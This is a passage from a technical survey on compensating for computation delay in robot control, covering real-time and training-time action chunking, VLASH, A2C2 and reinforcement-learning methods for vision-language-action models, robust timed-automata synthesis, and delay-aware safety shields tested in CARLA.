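It compares Â with the old chunk's remaining actions, Y, and adds a correction to v that reduces the difference:

correction = min(β, (1 − τ)/(τr²)) · (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) ∂Â/∂A

with r² = (1 − τ)² / (τ² + (1 − τ)²).

The derivative ∂Â/∂A measures how changing the unfinished chunk would affect the finished one. Computing it takes a backward pass through the network at every step, which makes the method slower than ordinary generation. The factor in front sets the strength of the correction. With five steps and no cap, it would be infinite at the first step and then 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25. Uncapped corrections made the algorithm unstable, so Black and colleagues cap the factor at β = 5, which affects only the first step.

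W contains one weight for each action. The first d actions have a weight of 1. The last s actions have a weight of 0, because the old chunk doesn't extend that far. Between them the weight falls smoothly:

Wᵢ = cᵢ · (e^cᵢ − 1)/(e − 1), where cᵢ = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

For a chunk of 16 actions with d = 4 and s = 5, this gives:

| Action number i | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11–15 |
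|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

The robot never executes the first d actions of the new chunk. They are there to make the later actions fit the motion already under way. If d is small, they may not be enough to stop the model from changing plans right after them. The intermediate weights favour the old plan but still let the model change it in response to the new observation.

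Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 throwing, catching and balancing tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator. It coped better with delay than naive switching and averaging, and it also beat bidirectional decoding, which generates many chunks and picks one that fits. When Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Leave No Observation Behind*, real-time chunking's success rate still fell from 90.9% without delay to 62.9% at d = 4, while naive switching's fell from 90.8% to 51.2%.

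On real robots, extra delay did not seem to harm real-time chunking. Black and colleagues used π0.5 to control two arms in six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding mixed laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They ran 480 trials, which took 28 hours of robot time, and measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had the same throughput at the normal delay of about six periods as with an extra 100 or 200 ms of latency. The pausing robot's throughput fell steadily as latency increased.

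Real-time chunking was faster even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, which suggests that it also made fewer mistakes. Its final score was much higher on the candle task, the only one in which the robot couldn't try again after a failure.

The simulated and real results probably differ because the tasks differ. Most of the objects in the real tasks stay still while the model computes, so an old image remains useful. In Kinetix, objects keep moving and random noise disturbs the motors. A four-period delay in Kinetix also covered half of each eight-action chunk, while a 16-period delay covered only a third of each π0.5 chunk. The real-robot experiments show that continuous motion matters, but they provide little evidence about tasks that need fast reactions.

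### Training a model to continue a chunk

The guidance adds to the delay it is meant to hide, raising π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 ms in Black and colleagues' tests. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes this extra delay by teaching the model during training to continue a chunk.

The modified network receives a separate value of τ for each action, so it can treat some actions as finished and others as still noisy. During training, it receives the first d actions of each demonstrated chunk without noise, with τ set to 1, and the loss counts errors only in the remaining actions. Because the delay will vary in use, d is chosen at random during training. On the robot, the model receives the actions it is about to execute and generates the rest as usual.

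In Kinetix, the trained version did better than the guided one at delays of two or more periods, and its lead grew with the delay. It did very slightly worse at delays of zero and one. Black and colleagues also tested both versions with π0.6, a newer VLA, on building a cardboard box and making espresso. The trained version had a total latency of 108 ms and the guided version 135 ms, but their success rates and speeds were similar.

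The trained version can use only the first d actions of the old chunk. It has no equivalent of the intermediate weights, so the plan can again change just after the switch. As a remedy, *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) proposes dividing each chunk into three parts during training. The first d actions are fixed, the next group is influenced by the old chunk, and the rest are free. The designer chooses where the middle group ends. If that group is empty, the method is the same as ordinary training-time chunking.

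### Predicting where the robot will be

Both kinds of chunking make the motion continuous, but the model still receives the robot's position from before the computation started. Tang and colleagues' method, VLASH, replaces that position with a prediction. The robot already knows which actions it will execute while the model computes, so for small position changes it can simply add them up:

predicted state = current state + the next d actions

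If a gripper is at 10 cm and the next two actions each move it 1 cm, the model receives 12 cm as the gripper's position. This is the same idea as predicting the state of the Furuta pendulum, but VLASH predicts only the state of the robot's own body. The camera image is still old, and the model gets no information about where a moving ball will be.

Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs rely too little on the robot's measured position for this to work without training. They therefore fine-tune the model on examples that pair an image from time t with the robot state and correct actions from a slightly later time, t + δ. The same image appears with several different correct actions, so the model has to use the robot state to choose among them.

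At d = 4 in Kinetix, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of trials, compared with 51.2% for naive switching. Tang and colleagues predicted the robot's state by running the simulator forward. This helped VLASH because the prediction used exactly the right physics, although its random noise differed from that in the actual run. A real robot would need its own model of how its actions affect its motion.

In real-world table tennis, a robot running π0.5 with VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves, but it returned none with pausing, naive switching or real-time chunking. In whack-a-mole, VLASH averaged 28.8 hits per round, compared with 11.0 for real-time chunking. Every method merged pairs of actions into single larger moves to make the robot fast enough.

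These results qualify the earlier finding that delay does not affect real-time chunking. For the desktop version of the graphics card used in these games, Tang and colleagues calculate a worst-case reaction time of 99 ms with real-time chunking and 59 ms with VLASH. That 40 ms difference matters when a robot is hitting a ball, though hardly at all when it is folding a shirt. Each method was tested on only 20 serves, so the exact size of VLASH's advantage in these games is uncertain.

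### Correcting each action with a new observation

Sendai and colleagues take a different approach, called A2C2, which adds a second, much faster network. The large model produces chunks as usual. In every control period, the small network takes the newest observation and calculates a correction to the action that is about to run:

executed action = planned action + correction

The network also receives the planned action and that action's position in the chunk, which indicates how old the plan is. The version for VLAs also takes the written instruction and some of the large model's internal features.

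Sendai and colleagues train the small network without trial and error and leave the large model unchanged. They run the large model on its original demonstrations and record the actions it plans from each observation. The small network then learns the difference between each planned action and what the human or expert did at that moment.

In Kinetix, A2C2 succeeded in 86.5% of trials at a delay of d = 4, only four points lower than without delay. But the correction network had about 310,000 parameters, roughly as many as the policy it was correcting. Although it needed far less computation per run, it was a capable controller running without simulated delay, so the result may partly show that a small, fast network can handle these tasks.

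In Sendai and colleagues' other test, the correction network was much smaller relative to the VLA. It had 32 million parameters, while the VLA, SmolVLA, had 450 million. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate.

| Actions executed per chunk | Delay d | Naive switching | A2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 72.2% | 81.6% |
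| 40 | 10 | 64.4% | 84.2% |

A2C2 improved the success rate by seven to nine points even with no delay, so delay compensation can't account for the whole 20-point gain at d = 10. Some of it probably comes from correcting SmolVLA's ordinary mistakes.

### Comparing the four methods

The original papers used different models, software and delays. Agouzoul built shared software for all four methods and tested them at much longer delays, but only in simulation.

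On ten Kinetix tasks with 16-action chunks, A2C2 stayed above 90% at delays up to d = 8, where naive switching fell below 40%. VLASH came second at short delays. Training-time chunking did about as well as real-time chunking at delays of zero and one, and better at longer delays. When Agouzoul lengthened the chunks to 30 actions and the delay to as much as 15 periods, the methods ranked in much the same order, but real-time chunking was now barely better than naive switching at long delays. Agouzoul suggests that real-time chunking's guidance, which relies on a linear approximation, becomes less accurate as the fixed part of the chunk grows.

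The LIBERO tests used SmolVLA with 50-action chunks. Each success rate comes from 400 trials, ten on each of 40 tasks:

| Method | d = 0 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Training-time chunking, trained on delays up to 4 | about 57% | about 33% |
| Training-time chunking, trained on delays up to 8 | about 60% | about 25% |
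| VLASH, trained on delays up to 16 | 57–61% | about 56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

At delays of 4 to 15 periods, A2C2 led the next-best method by about ten points. At 20 periods, it led VLASH by only two points, which is within the margin of error for 400 trials. A 20-period delay is realistic for SmolVLA, which took 405 ms per chunk on an RTX 3090, an older graphics card. At 50 Hz, that is about 20 periods.

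VLASH had an unfair advantage in these tests. It predicts the robot's state by adding up actions, but LIBERO describes the state with nine numbers and each action with seven, so they can't be added directly. Agouzoul instead gave the model the true future states from the demonstration data, as the VLASH developers' own LIBERO software does. No real robot has this information, so the VLASH results are an upper limit. Tang and colleagues' LIBERO scores, which hardly fell at delays of up to three periods, may have the same weakness. A similar shortcut made little difference when Agouzoul tried it in Kinetix, but the robot's motion may be harder to predict elsewhere.

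Training-time chunking held up well in Kinetix but badly on LIBERO. Agouzoul's explanation is that longer chunks increase the ratio of fixed actions to free ones, but they decrease it. At d = 8, a 16-action chunk has eight fixed and eight free actions, while a 50-action chunk has eight fixed and 42 free.

The number of actions executed from each chunk seems a more likely cause. In the Kinetix delay tests, the robot switched chunks as often as the delay allowed, but in the LIBERO tests it executed all 50 actions in each chunk. On a real robot, a delay of 20 periods would limit the robot to 30 actions, because it needs the other 20 to keep moving during the next computation. Both forms of chunking rely on those leftover actions to join the chunks, so the LIBERO setting may have put them at a disadvantage. The setting also favoured A2C2, because at d = 20 the last action in a chunk comes from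 an observation 69 periods old, and only A2C2 updates that action using a newer observation.

Other details may have affected real-time chunking's scores. It scored 14 points more than naive switching at d = 0, although there was no delay to compensate for and both used the same trained model. This may be because it replanned more often, since its listed settings include a minimum execution horizon of 10. Also, in Agouzoul's formula the weights fall from 1 to 0 within the first d actions, whereas the original formula gives all of those actions a weight of 1. If the software follows Agouzoul's formula, the comparison underestimates the method.

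In Kinetix, the range of training delays also mattered more for VLASH than for training-time chunking. VLASH trained on a wide range did better at long delays but lost almost ten points at short ones, while training-time chunking scored nearly the same whatever range it was trained on. The chunking result conflicts with Black and colleagues' warning that designers must choose the training delays carefully. On LIBERO, however, training on delays up to 8 gave a worse result at d = 20 than training on delays up to 4, so the Kinetix finding may not hold for larger models.

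### What the methods cost

Agouzoul also measured the costs for SmolVLA:

| Method | Extra training | Computation per chunk, relative to naive switching | Time to produce a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | None | 1.00 | 405 ms |
| Real-time chunking | None | 1.20 | 470 ms |
| Training-time chunking | 5,000 steps of fine-tuning | 1.00 | 403 ms |
| VLASH | 5,000 steps of fine-tuning with shifted states | 1.00, plus the state prediction | Not measured |
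| A2C2 | 200,000 steps for the small network | 1.75 | 412 ms, including one correction |

Real-time chunking triples the work of generating actions, but SmolVLA spends about 90% of its computation on images and instructions, so the total rises by only a fifth. In Kinetix, where the policy has no images to process, the total tripled. The increase also depends on how well engineers have optimised the rest of the model. On an H100, Tang and colleagues measured 23 ms for π0.5 without guidance and 48 ms with it.

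A2C2 uses the most computation because its small network runs 50 times per chunk. It adds little delay because each correction takes only about 7 ms on the RTX 3090, which fits within a 20 ms control period. However, the correction network may have to share the processor with the large model. The camera also adds delay, about 30 ms in the peg-insertion experiment, so the newest observation could already be more than one control period old.

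Training-time chunking saves time on every chunk, but it would take about 2.9 million robot episodes to save as much computation as its training used, so the reason to choose it is the shorter delay. Agouzoul recommends real-time chunking at short delays for developers who can't retrain their model, and A2C2 for models with long chunks. The tests used a fixed delay in each run and no physical robots, so they don't show how the methods handle jitter.

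### Reinforcement learning with a slow model

All four methods start from a model trained to imitate demonstrations, and none is designed to make it perform much better than those demonstrations. Developers increasingly follow this training with reinforcement learning to improve VLAs, but a learning algorithm that doesn't account for the delay may attribute a result to the wrong action.

Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning to Act While Waiting* with a method called ARLI. It leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to choose the normally random numbers from which the VLA generates each chunk. Different numbers produce different chunks, so the small policy can steer the VLA towards actions that earn more reward.

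The small policy receives the observation from the start of the computation and the actions that the robot will execute while the computation runs. Together, these form the enlarged state of a delayed decision process. ARLI also gives the small policy a newer observation. This is possible because a VLA processes the images and the instruction first and uses the random numbers only when it starts to generate actions, so the small policy can wait until then and use the latest sensor readings.

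Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much value the delay can cost. Let k be the number of actions in a chunk and γ the discount factor. Let ω be the most that a perfect planner could lose by choosing its next chunk d steps early, and so without the last d observations. The learned policy's loss is then at most

ω / (1 − γ^(k − d))

The formula adds up the losses from choosing each chunk early. The policy chooses a new chunk every k − d steps and can lose up to ω each time, with later losses discounted. With k = 20, d = 10 and γ = 0.99, the total loss is at most about 10.5 times ω. If a success is worth 1 and each early choice loses at most 0.01, the total loss can't exceed about 0.105. ω is zero in a fully predictable world.

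The limit applies when the learning algorithm has found the best policy available to it. It compares that policy with the best one that uses chunks without delay, so it leaves out what the robot loses by using chunks at all. To use the limit, an engineer would also need to know ω for the task.

Zhu and colleagues tested ARLI with π0.5 on two real robot arms. The tasks were to plug a power connector into an inverter box, put a shoe in a narrow bag, and position a bag with both arms. Success rates rose from around 40% to nearly 100% on all three tasks within 100 to 125 attempts. The same learning method without the extra information had difficulty reaching 80% on two tasks and took almost twice as long on the third.

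The pending actions accounted for most of this improvement. A version of ARLI without the newer observation did about as well on two of the three tasks but didn't reach a high success rate on the third, bag placement. The newer observation may have added little partly because it arrived only three control periods (50 ms at the robot's 60 Hz) after the first, out of a total delay of ten periods.

Dong and colleagues' method, Real-Time EXPO-FT, uses newer information than ARLI does. While the robot is moving, the VLA generates several candidate chunks, using training-time chunking to make them fit the current motion. When the robot is ready for a new chunk, a small editing policy adjusts each candidate using the latest observation. Another network estimates the value of every original and edited candidate, and the robot executes the one with the highest estimate. The edits have a fixed maximum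 size, so the executed chunk stays close to one the VLA proposed.

They tested it on four tasks with moving objects: passing an object between robots, balancing a ball, kicking in table soccer and picking up a moving object. With at most ten minutes of practice on the robot, the average number of successes in 30 trials rose from 12.5 (42%) to 29 (97%). In Kinetix, the method beat all the others in all ten environments, including some with no delay.

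Delay still matters. In this method, only the VLA's proposals are late, while the edit and the final choice use the latest observation. But unlike A2C2, it edits only once per chunk, so the robot executes the rest of the chunk without further corrections.

The two reinforcement-learning studies had different results on the value of small corrections. Zhu and colleagues also tested a policy that learned by trial and error to correct every action using the current state. It reacted faster than ARLI but succeeded clearly less often in their simulations, so fresh observations alone were evidently not enough there. A correction policy can only adjust the plan it receives, whereas ARLI can steer the VLA towards a different plan. Real-Time EXPO-FT can also change plans, because it edits several candidates and then chooses among them.

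## Synthesised controllers and shields that need time to react

The methods so far raise a policy's average success rate under delay, but none guarantees that a robot will avoid a particular failure. Synthesis can guarantee this for every case that a model allows. But if the model leaves out reaction time, the guarantee may apply to a controller that no computer can run.

### Timed automata and winning strategies

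A timed automaton consists of locations joined by transitions, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset some clocks to zero, and it can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks such as x ≤ 2.

An algorithm synthesises a controller by treating the automaton as a game between the controller and its environment, as in the conveyor-belt example. *Timed Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu, 2011) studies a version in which both players propose a waiting time and an action, and the action with the shorter wait takes place. The controller can't win by stopping time, for example by acting at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 seconds and so on, so that a deadline at one second never arrives.

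Clocks can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm groups combinations of these values into a finite number of regions. All combinations in a region have the same whole-number parts and the same order of fractional parts, so they allow the same transitions. If there are three clocks and the guards compare them with numbers up to 10, each location has at most about 511,000 regions. If the specification is to avoid bad locations, the algorithm marks their regions as losing, then works backwards, adding every region from which the environment can force the game into a losing one. A winning strategy stays in the remaining regions.

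### Correct strategies that no computer can run

*Almost ASAP Semantics* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin) gives an example in which a controller exchanges three signals with a machine. The controller sends a request, A, every second. The machine replies with B once it has received A and a second has passed since the last acknowledgement. The controller then acknowledges B by sending C. The machine fails if C doesn't arrive within α seconds of A.

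With α = 1 and instant reactions, all three signals occur together at 1, 2, 3 seconds and so on, and the machine never fails. But suppose the controller takes 0.1 seconds to send C after it receives B:

| Round | A | B | C | Time from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 2.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | 3.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 10 | 10.0 s | 10.9 s | 11.0 s | 1.0 s |

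Each late C postpones the next B, so the machine fails in the tenth round. With a delay of one millisecond, it would fail in the thousandth round.

The controller could avoid this by reacting faster each time, with delays of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a second and so on, which never add up to a full second. By the twentieth round it would have to react in under a microsecond. The rule against stopping time doesn't exclude this strategy, because the controller still takes only a few actions per second.

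The strategy also depends on exact clocks, because the controller has to send each A exactly one second after the previous one, and real clocks can run slightly fast or slow.

### Adding a tolerance to the model

De Wulf and colleagues let the designer keep the simple model with instant reactions, but they change how a verifier interprets it. Their "Almost ASAP" semantics (ASAP stands for "as soon as possible") has a tolerance Δ, which applies in three places:

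- The controller may wait up to Δ after an action becomes due.
- Up to Δ may pass between an event and the controller's response to it.
- Each guard widens by Δ at both ends, so 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 becomes 2 − Δ ≤ x ≤ 3 + Δ.

The verifier checks every behaviour that these tolerances allow. A controller that is correct for one value of Δ is also correct for any smaller value, so running it on a faster computer can't break the guarantee. De Wulf and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold in some other settings, such as scheduling, where a faster component can make the whole system worse.

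They also prove that a simple program can run the controller. The program repeats a loop in which it reads the time, looks for new events, checks the guards and takes at most one transition. If the loop takes at most Δ_L and the digital clock ticks every Δ_P, the program keeps the guarantee when

3Δ_L + 4Δ_P < Δ

The proof adds up four errors:

| Source of error | Largest size |
|---|---|
| The program widens its guards so that it can't miss a brief opportunity between loops | Δ_L + 2Δ_P |
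| It rounds the current time down to a tick | Δ_P |
| It doesn't record exactly when it last reset a clock | Δ_L + Δ_P |
| It acts some time after reading the clock | Δ_L |

If the clock can also run fast or slow by a fraction ε, the condition becomes

(2εM + (3 + ε)Δ_L + (4 + 2ε)Δ_P) / (1 − ε) < Δ

where M is the largest number that the controller compares with a clock.

In the three-signal example with α = 2, the controller is correct for any Δ below ⅓ of a second. The lag still grows at first, but the controller sends a new request only after it has acknowledged the last reply. Once the lag reaches about a second, the next request is late too, and the lag stops growing.

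De Wulf and colleagues consider running this controller on LEGO Mindstorms, a programmable toy, with a 6 ms loop, a 1 ms tick and a clock error of at most 1%. They take M as 2 seconds, which makes the left side of the condition about 63 ms, well under the limit of 333 ms. The condition would still hold if the loop took as long as 95 ms.

Clock error accounts for 40 of those 63 ms, more than the loop and the ticks together. If the controller had to time a wait of 60 seconds, a 1% clock error would add 1.2 seconds. The condition would then fail however fast the processor was, so the designer would need a more accurate clock. Failing the condition doesn't prove that the controller will go wrong, because the formula adds up the worst-case error from each source.

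### The implementability problem

With α = 1, no positive tolerance works. The implementability problem asks whether an automaton A has any tolerance that does:

Is there a Δ > 0 such that Reach(A_Δ) ∩ Bad = ∅?

Here Reach(A_Δ) is the set of states the automaton can enter with tolerance Δ, and Bad is the set of forbidden states. *Robustness and Implementability of Timed Automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2004) showed that an algorithm can always answer this question and that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking the exact model is in the same class, so allowing for small timing errors doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder.

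Trying ever smaller tolerances could never prove that no tolerance works. De Wulf and colleagues illustrate this with an automaton that has two clocks, a and b, and moves between two locations, P and Q. It starts in P with a = 1 and b = 0. It can move from P to Q while a ≤ 2, and this move resets a. It can return to P when b ≥ 2, and this move resets b.

If the forbidden state is arriving in Q with b ≥ 2, an automaton with exact clocks can never reach it. The automaton can initially stay in P for at most one second, so b is at most 1 when it reaches Q. It then has to stay in Q for at least another second before b reaches 2, so a is at least 1 when the automaton returns to P. The same limits therefore apply in every round.

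With tolerance Δ, the automaton can leave P as late as a = 2 + Δ and leave Q as early as b = 2 − Δ. If it does both every time, b is larger by 2Δ at each arrival in Q. For Δ = 0.1:

| Arrival in Q | Value of a on entering P | Value of b on arriving in Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2nd | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4th | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 5th | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 6th | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The automaton reaches the forbidden state on the sixth arrival. A smaller tolerance only postpones this. Each round takes just under two seconds, so the failure can occur after about 17 minutes with a tolerance of 1 ms, and after about 12 days with a tolerance of 1 microsecond. These times assume the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction, but a guarantee has to cover that case. A test lasting a few hours could easily miss the failure.

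Puri's 1998 algorithm finds such failures without following every round. The exact automaton can repeat a loop for any value of a between 0 and 2 on entering P, because it can leave P at a = 2 and leave Q at b = 2. With exact clocks, a run that starts at a = 1 can never reach the loops with lower values, but the smallest error moves it to a neighbouring loop. The algorithm adds such neighbouring loops to the set of reachable states and repeats this until it finds no more. Puri designed it for clocks that run fast or slow. De Wulf and colleagues proved that widened guards lead to the same set of states as the errors shrink towards zero, so the algorithm also solves the implementability problem.

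Even if a controller is proved implementable, its tolerance might be only a nanosecond, so an engineer needs to know the tolerance before choosing a computer. If one tolerance is safe, every smaller one is too, so the engineer can find the largest safe tolerance by binary search, running the verifier at each step.

### Strategies that allow for jitter

De Wulf and colleagues start with a finished controller and check how much timing error it can take. Chatterjee and colleagues include the error in the game, so the algorithm looks for a strategy that can tolerate it. They distinguish limit-robust strategies, which allow some jitter in every action but can let the amount shrink towards zero over time, from bounded-robust strategies, which allow at least a fixed amount in every action.

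In their example, the controller must visit two locations in turn forever. At most one second may pass between visits to the first, and more than one second must pass between visits to the second. The gap between reaching the second location and returning to the first therefore shrinks every round, but it can't fall below zero. If the gap starts at half a second and every action has 10 ms of jitter, the controller may run out of time after 50 rounds. A limit-robust strategy can continue forever by using half of the remaining gap each round, but it needs ever more precise timing. Only a bounded-robust strategy is a realistic target for a computer with a known amount of jitter.

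The algorithm for bounded-robust strategies can be slow. With three clocks and a jitter of 1/100 of a time unit, the published upper bound on its running time includes a factor of at least 100⁵, or ten billion. Chatterjee and colleagues left open how to decide whether a given game can be won under some fixed amount of jitter.

Later researchers answered this for a simpler game, in which the controller must keep returning to a chosen set of locations and the opponent can only lengthen or shorten each of the controller's waits by up to δ. They showed that deciding whether the controller can win for some δ > 0 is PSPACE-complete. They excluded punctual guards, which are true only at a single instant, such as x = 2, because any change to the wait would miss that instant.

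*Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (Barbot, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2024) allows punctual guards, which require a transition to happen at an exact time. In the paper's game, the controller takes these transitions exactly on time, while the opponent can disturb all the others. The algorithm looks for a cycle in which the controller can always bring the clocks back close to their starting values, so that errors don't build up. The problem remains in PSPACE.

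Barbot and colleagues justify the exact transitions by noting that some components may have sufficiently reliable clocks. That is reasonable if their timing error is far smaller than δ. But even a good digital clock advances in discrete ticks, so a designer who marks a transition as exact still has to check that its real timing error is harmless.

### Shields for late observations

A shield extends these methods to policies that nobody has verified, such as neural networks. It checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead the system to break a safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates why a good score doesn't guarantee safety. In a simulated world with slippery ground next to lava, an agent trained without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields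 had few accidents and reached high rewards early.

An ordinary shield is computed by solving a safety game played in discrete steps. The solution is the most permissive winning strategy, which allows every action after which the agent can still stay safe forever. This minimises interference but assumes that the shield receives the current state.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for systems where observations of the state arrive up to d steps late. The shield uses the last observed state and a record of the d actions taken since. Learned policies under delay use the same enlarged state, but a shield has to be safe for the worst state the world could now be in.

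Suppose a robot and a child are in a long corridor. In each step the robot can move up to two cells in either direction, and then the child can move one. The shield's latest observation, from three steps ago, shows them six cells apart, and the robot has stayed still since. The child could now be anywhere from three to nine cells away. If the child is three cells away and the robot moves two cells toward the child, they could collide, so the shield blocks that move but still allows a move of one cell. If the observation were current, the shield would allow both moves.

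The set of safe actions for a delay of d steps comes from the set for d − 1:

Safe_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = ⋂ Safe_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d)

The intersection covers every state s′ that the environment could produce after action a₁ in state s, so an action stays on the list only if it is safe in all of those states. The algorithm then removes any action that could lead to a situation where the list is empty.

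The number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay, as in a delayed MDP. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an algorithm by Chen and colleagues that solves the game for delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it early.

Researchers also use the term "delay game" for games in which one player may wait to see more of the opponent's moves before responding. That delay helps the player who waits, whereas the delay here only takes information away.

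A shield can save memory by storing fewer past actions, but the states it can control must then be further from losing states. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves that, with a delay of d steps, a shield that stores only the last m of d actions can control only states at least d − m + 1 steps from the nearest losing state. For a three-step delay, this minimum distance is three steps if the shield stores one action and one step if it stores all three.

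### Driving tests and the cost of safety

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They took its standard automatic driver, made it more reckless, and let the shield override it.

In the first test, two cars approached a crossing with no traffic lights, and the shield controlled one of them. At each half-second step, each car could accelerate, brake or coast. The game described each car by its distance from the crossing, up to 100 m in 2 m increments, and its speed, up to 20 m/s in 1 m/s increments. That gives about 1.15 million states, or 31 million combinations with three pending actions.

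In the second test, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. The model assumed that a pedestrian could move 1 m in any direction per step, so with a delay of three steps, the shield had to allow for a pedestrian being up to 3 m from the last observed position.

There were no collisions in any of the crossing scenarios, and the car never broke the safety rule for pedestrians. With longer delays, the shields made the car brake earlier. They also switched on and off more often, because they guarded against the most dangerous thing the other car could do, and it usually did something less dangerous.

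These results show the method can handle a fairly detailed driving problem. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues don't report how often the car would have crashed with late observations and a shield designed for no delay, so we don't know how much the method helps.

They measured the cost of safety in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The numbers are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps:

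| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps reduced the score by 37%, although the shield intervened in only about 6% of steps. Cano Córdoba and colleagues explain that a shield with older information keeps the robot further from the child. Counting interventions therefore understates the loss in score, since one blocked move can force a long detour.

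The shields in this table choose the replacement action that keeps the robot, on average, the most steps away from an unsafe state. Another version prefers states that would remain safe under the longest delays. It intervened less often at delays of 0 to 2 steps, but the scores were nearly the same. Cano Córdoba later proved that the two measures can differ by any amount in some games, so the scores may not be as close in other tasks.

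Longer delays also make a shield slower to compute. For the crossing, the computation took 13 seconds for one step of delay, 48 for two and 167 for three. If the time kept growing about 3.5-fold per step, a shield for ten steps would take about 12 days. The engineer computes the shield before deployment, but the computation time still limits how short the model's time steps can be. A delay of 1.5 seconds is three steps if each step lasts half a second, but 75 steps if each lasts 20 ms.

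Coarse time steps overstate short delays, because a worst-case guarantee requires rounding each delay up to a whole step. The CARLA model therefore treats a latency of 40 ms as half a second.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The main objection to all these methods is that their proofs cover only the model. If the real car brakes more weakly than the model assumes, or an observation arrives later than the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies. In the CARLA study, for example, the published definition counts two cars as colliding only if they are at the same distance from the crossing. One car at the crossing and another 2 m away would count as safe, although real cars are longer than that. In the study's pedestrian test, the shield sometimes had no permitted action, which can't happen in the exact game. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to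 the grid.

One way to handle modelling errors is to make the model pessimistic. In CARLA, the designers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, so that most errors would make the car more cautious. This probably helps explain why the car stayed safe even when the shield had no permitted action. However, the pessimism also makes the car brake more than the situation requires, on top of the caution that the delay already adds.

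*Robust shielding* replaces the single model with a set of models. The shields in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) must work however an adversary chooses the environment's behaviour from a specified range. An engineer therefore doesn't need exact probabilities for what happens next, but still has to justify the range.

A newer type of shield also covers dangers that depend on motion. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes shields that limit speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating acceleration takes three successive positions, so the shield stores the last two and checks each possible next one. A limit on the k-th derivative of position requires exactly k stored positions. These shields assume that observations are current, so handling a delay of d steps would also require storing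 d pending actions. Cano and colleagues leave open how a shield acting in discrete steps affects continuous motion.

The limit on delay is often harder to justify than the model of the physics. On the accelerator chip that Sandha and colleagues measured, for example, a limit set while the chip ran only one network would have been too low by a factor of eight once it ran others too. The shield can hold observations that arrive early until the assumed delay has passed. If an observation arrives late, the system needs a fallback such as braking, and the designer has to prove that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might start.

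Designers can also reduce the delay the shield has to cover. Cano Córdoba and colleagues send the same late observations to the policy and the shield, but much of a large model's latency is its own computing time. A shield that looks up permitted actions in a table can wait for the model to finish, then check the action against a newer observation. The shield's delay then comes from the camera, the lookup and the motors, but not from the model. The newer observation still has to be correct, and when it comes from an imperfect vision system, the shield also needs a bound on that system's error, for example from conformal prediction.

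## Fitting a policy into a compute budget

Delay compensation and delay-aware shields treat a policy's computing time as fixed. A designer can also shorten it by running a smaller or less precise model or by limiting the computation for each decision. Both usually make the decisions worse, so the designer has to test whether the faster policy still performs better than the original on the actual machine.

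### Training a small policy to copy a large one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a larger or slower policy, the teacher. An engineer records the teacher's actions for a set D of observations, then adjusts the student to reduce the average difference:

loss = average over o in D of ‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖²

The teacher runs only during training, so it can be a huge network, a slow search or a table too large for the robot's memory.

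If D contains only situations the teacher reached, the student has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 steps. In a task of 520 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 41%, even though the student's action matches the teacher's in 99.9% of steps. A common remedy is to run the student, record the action the teacher would have taken in each situation the student reaches, and add these situations and actions to D.

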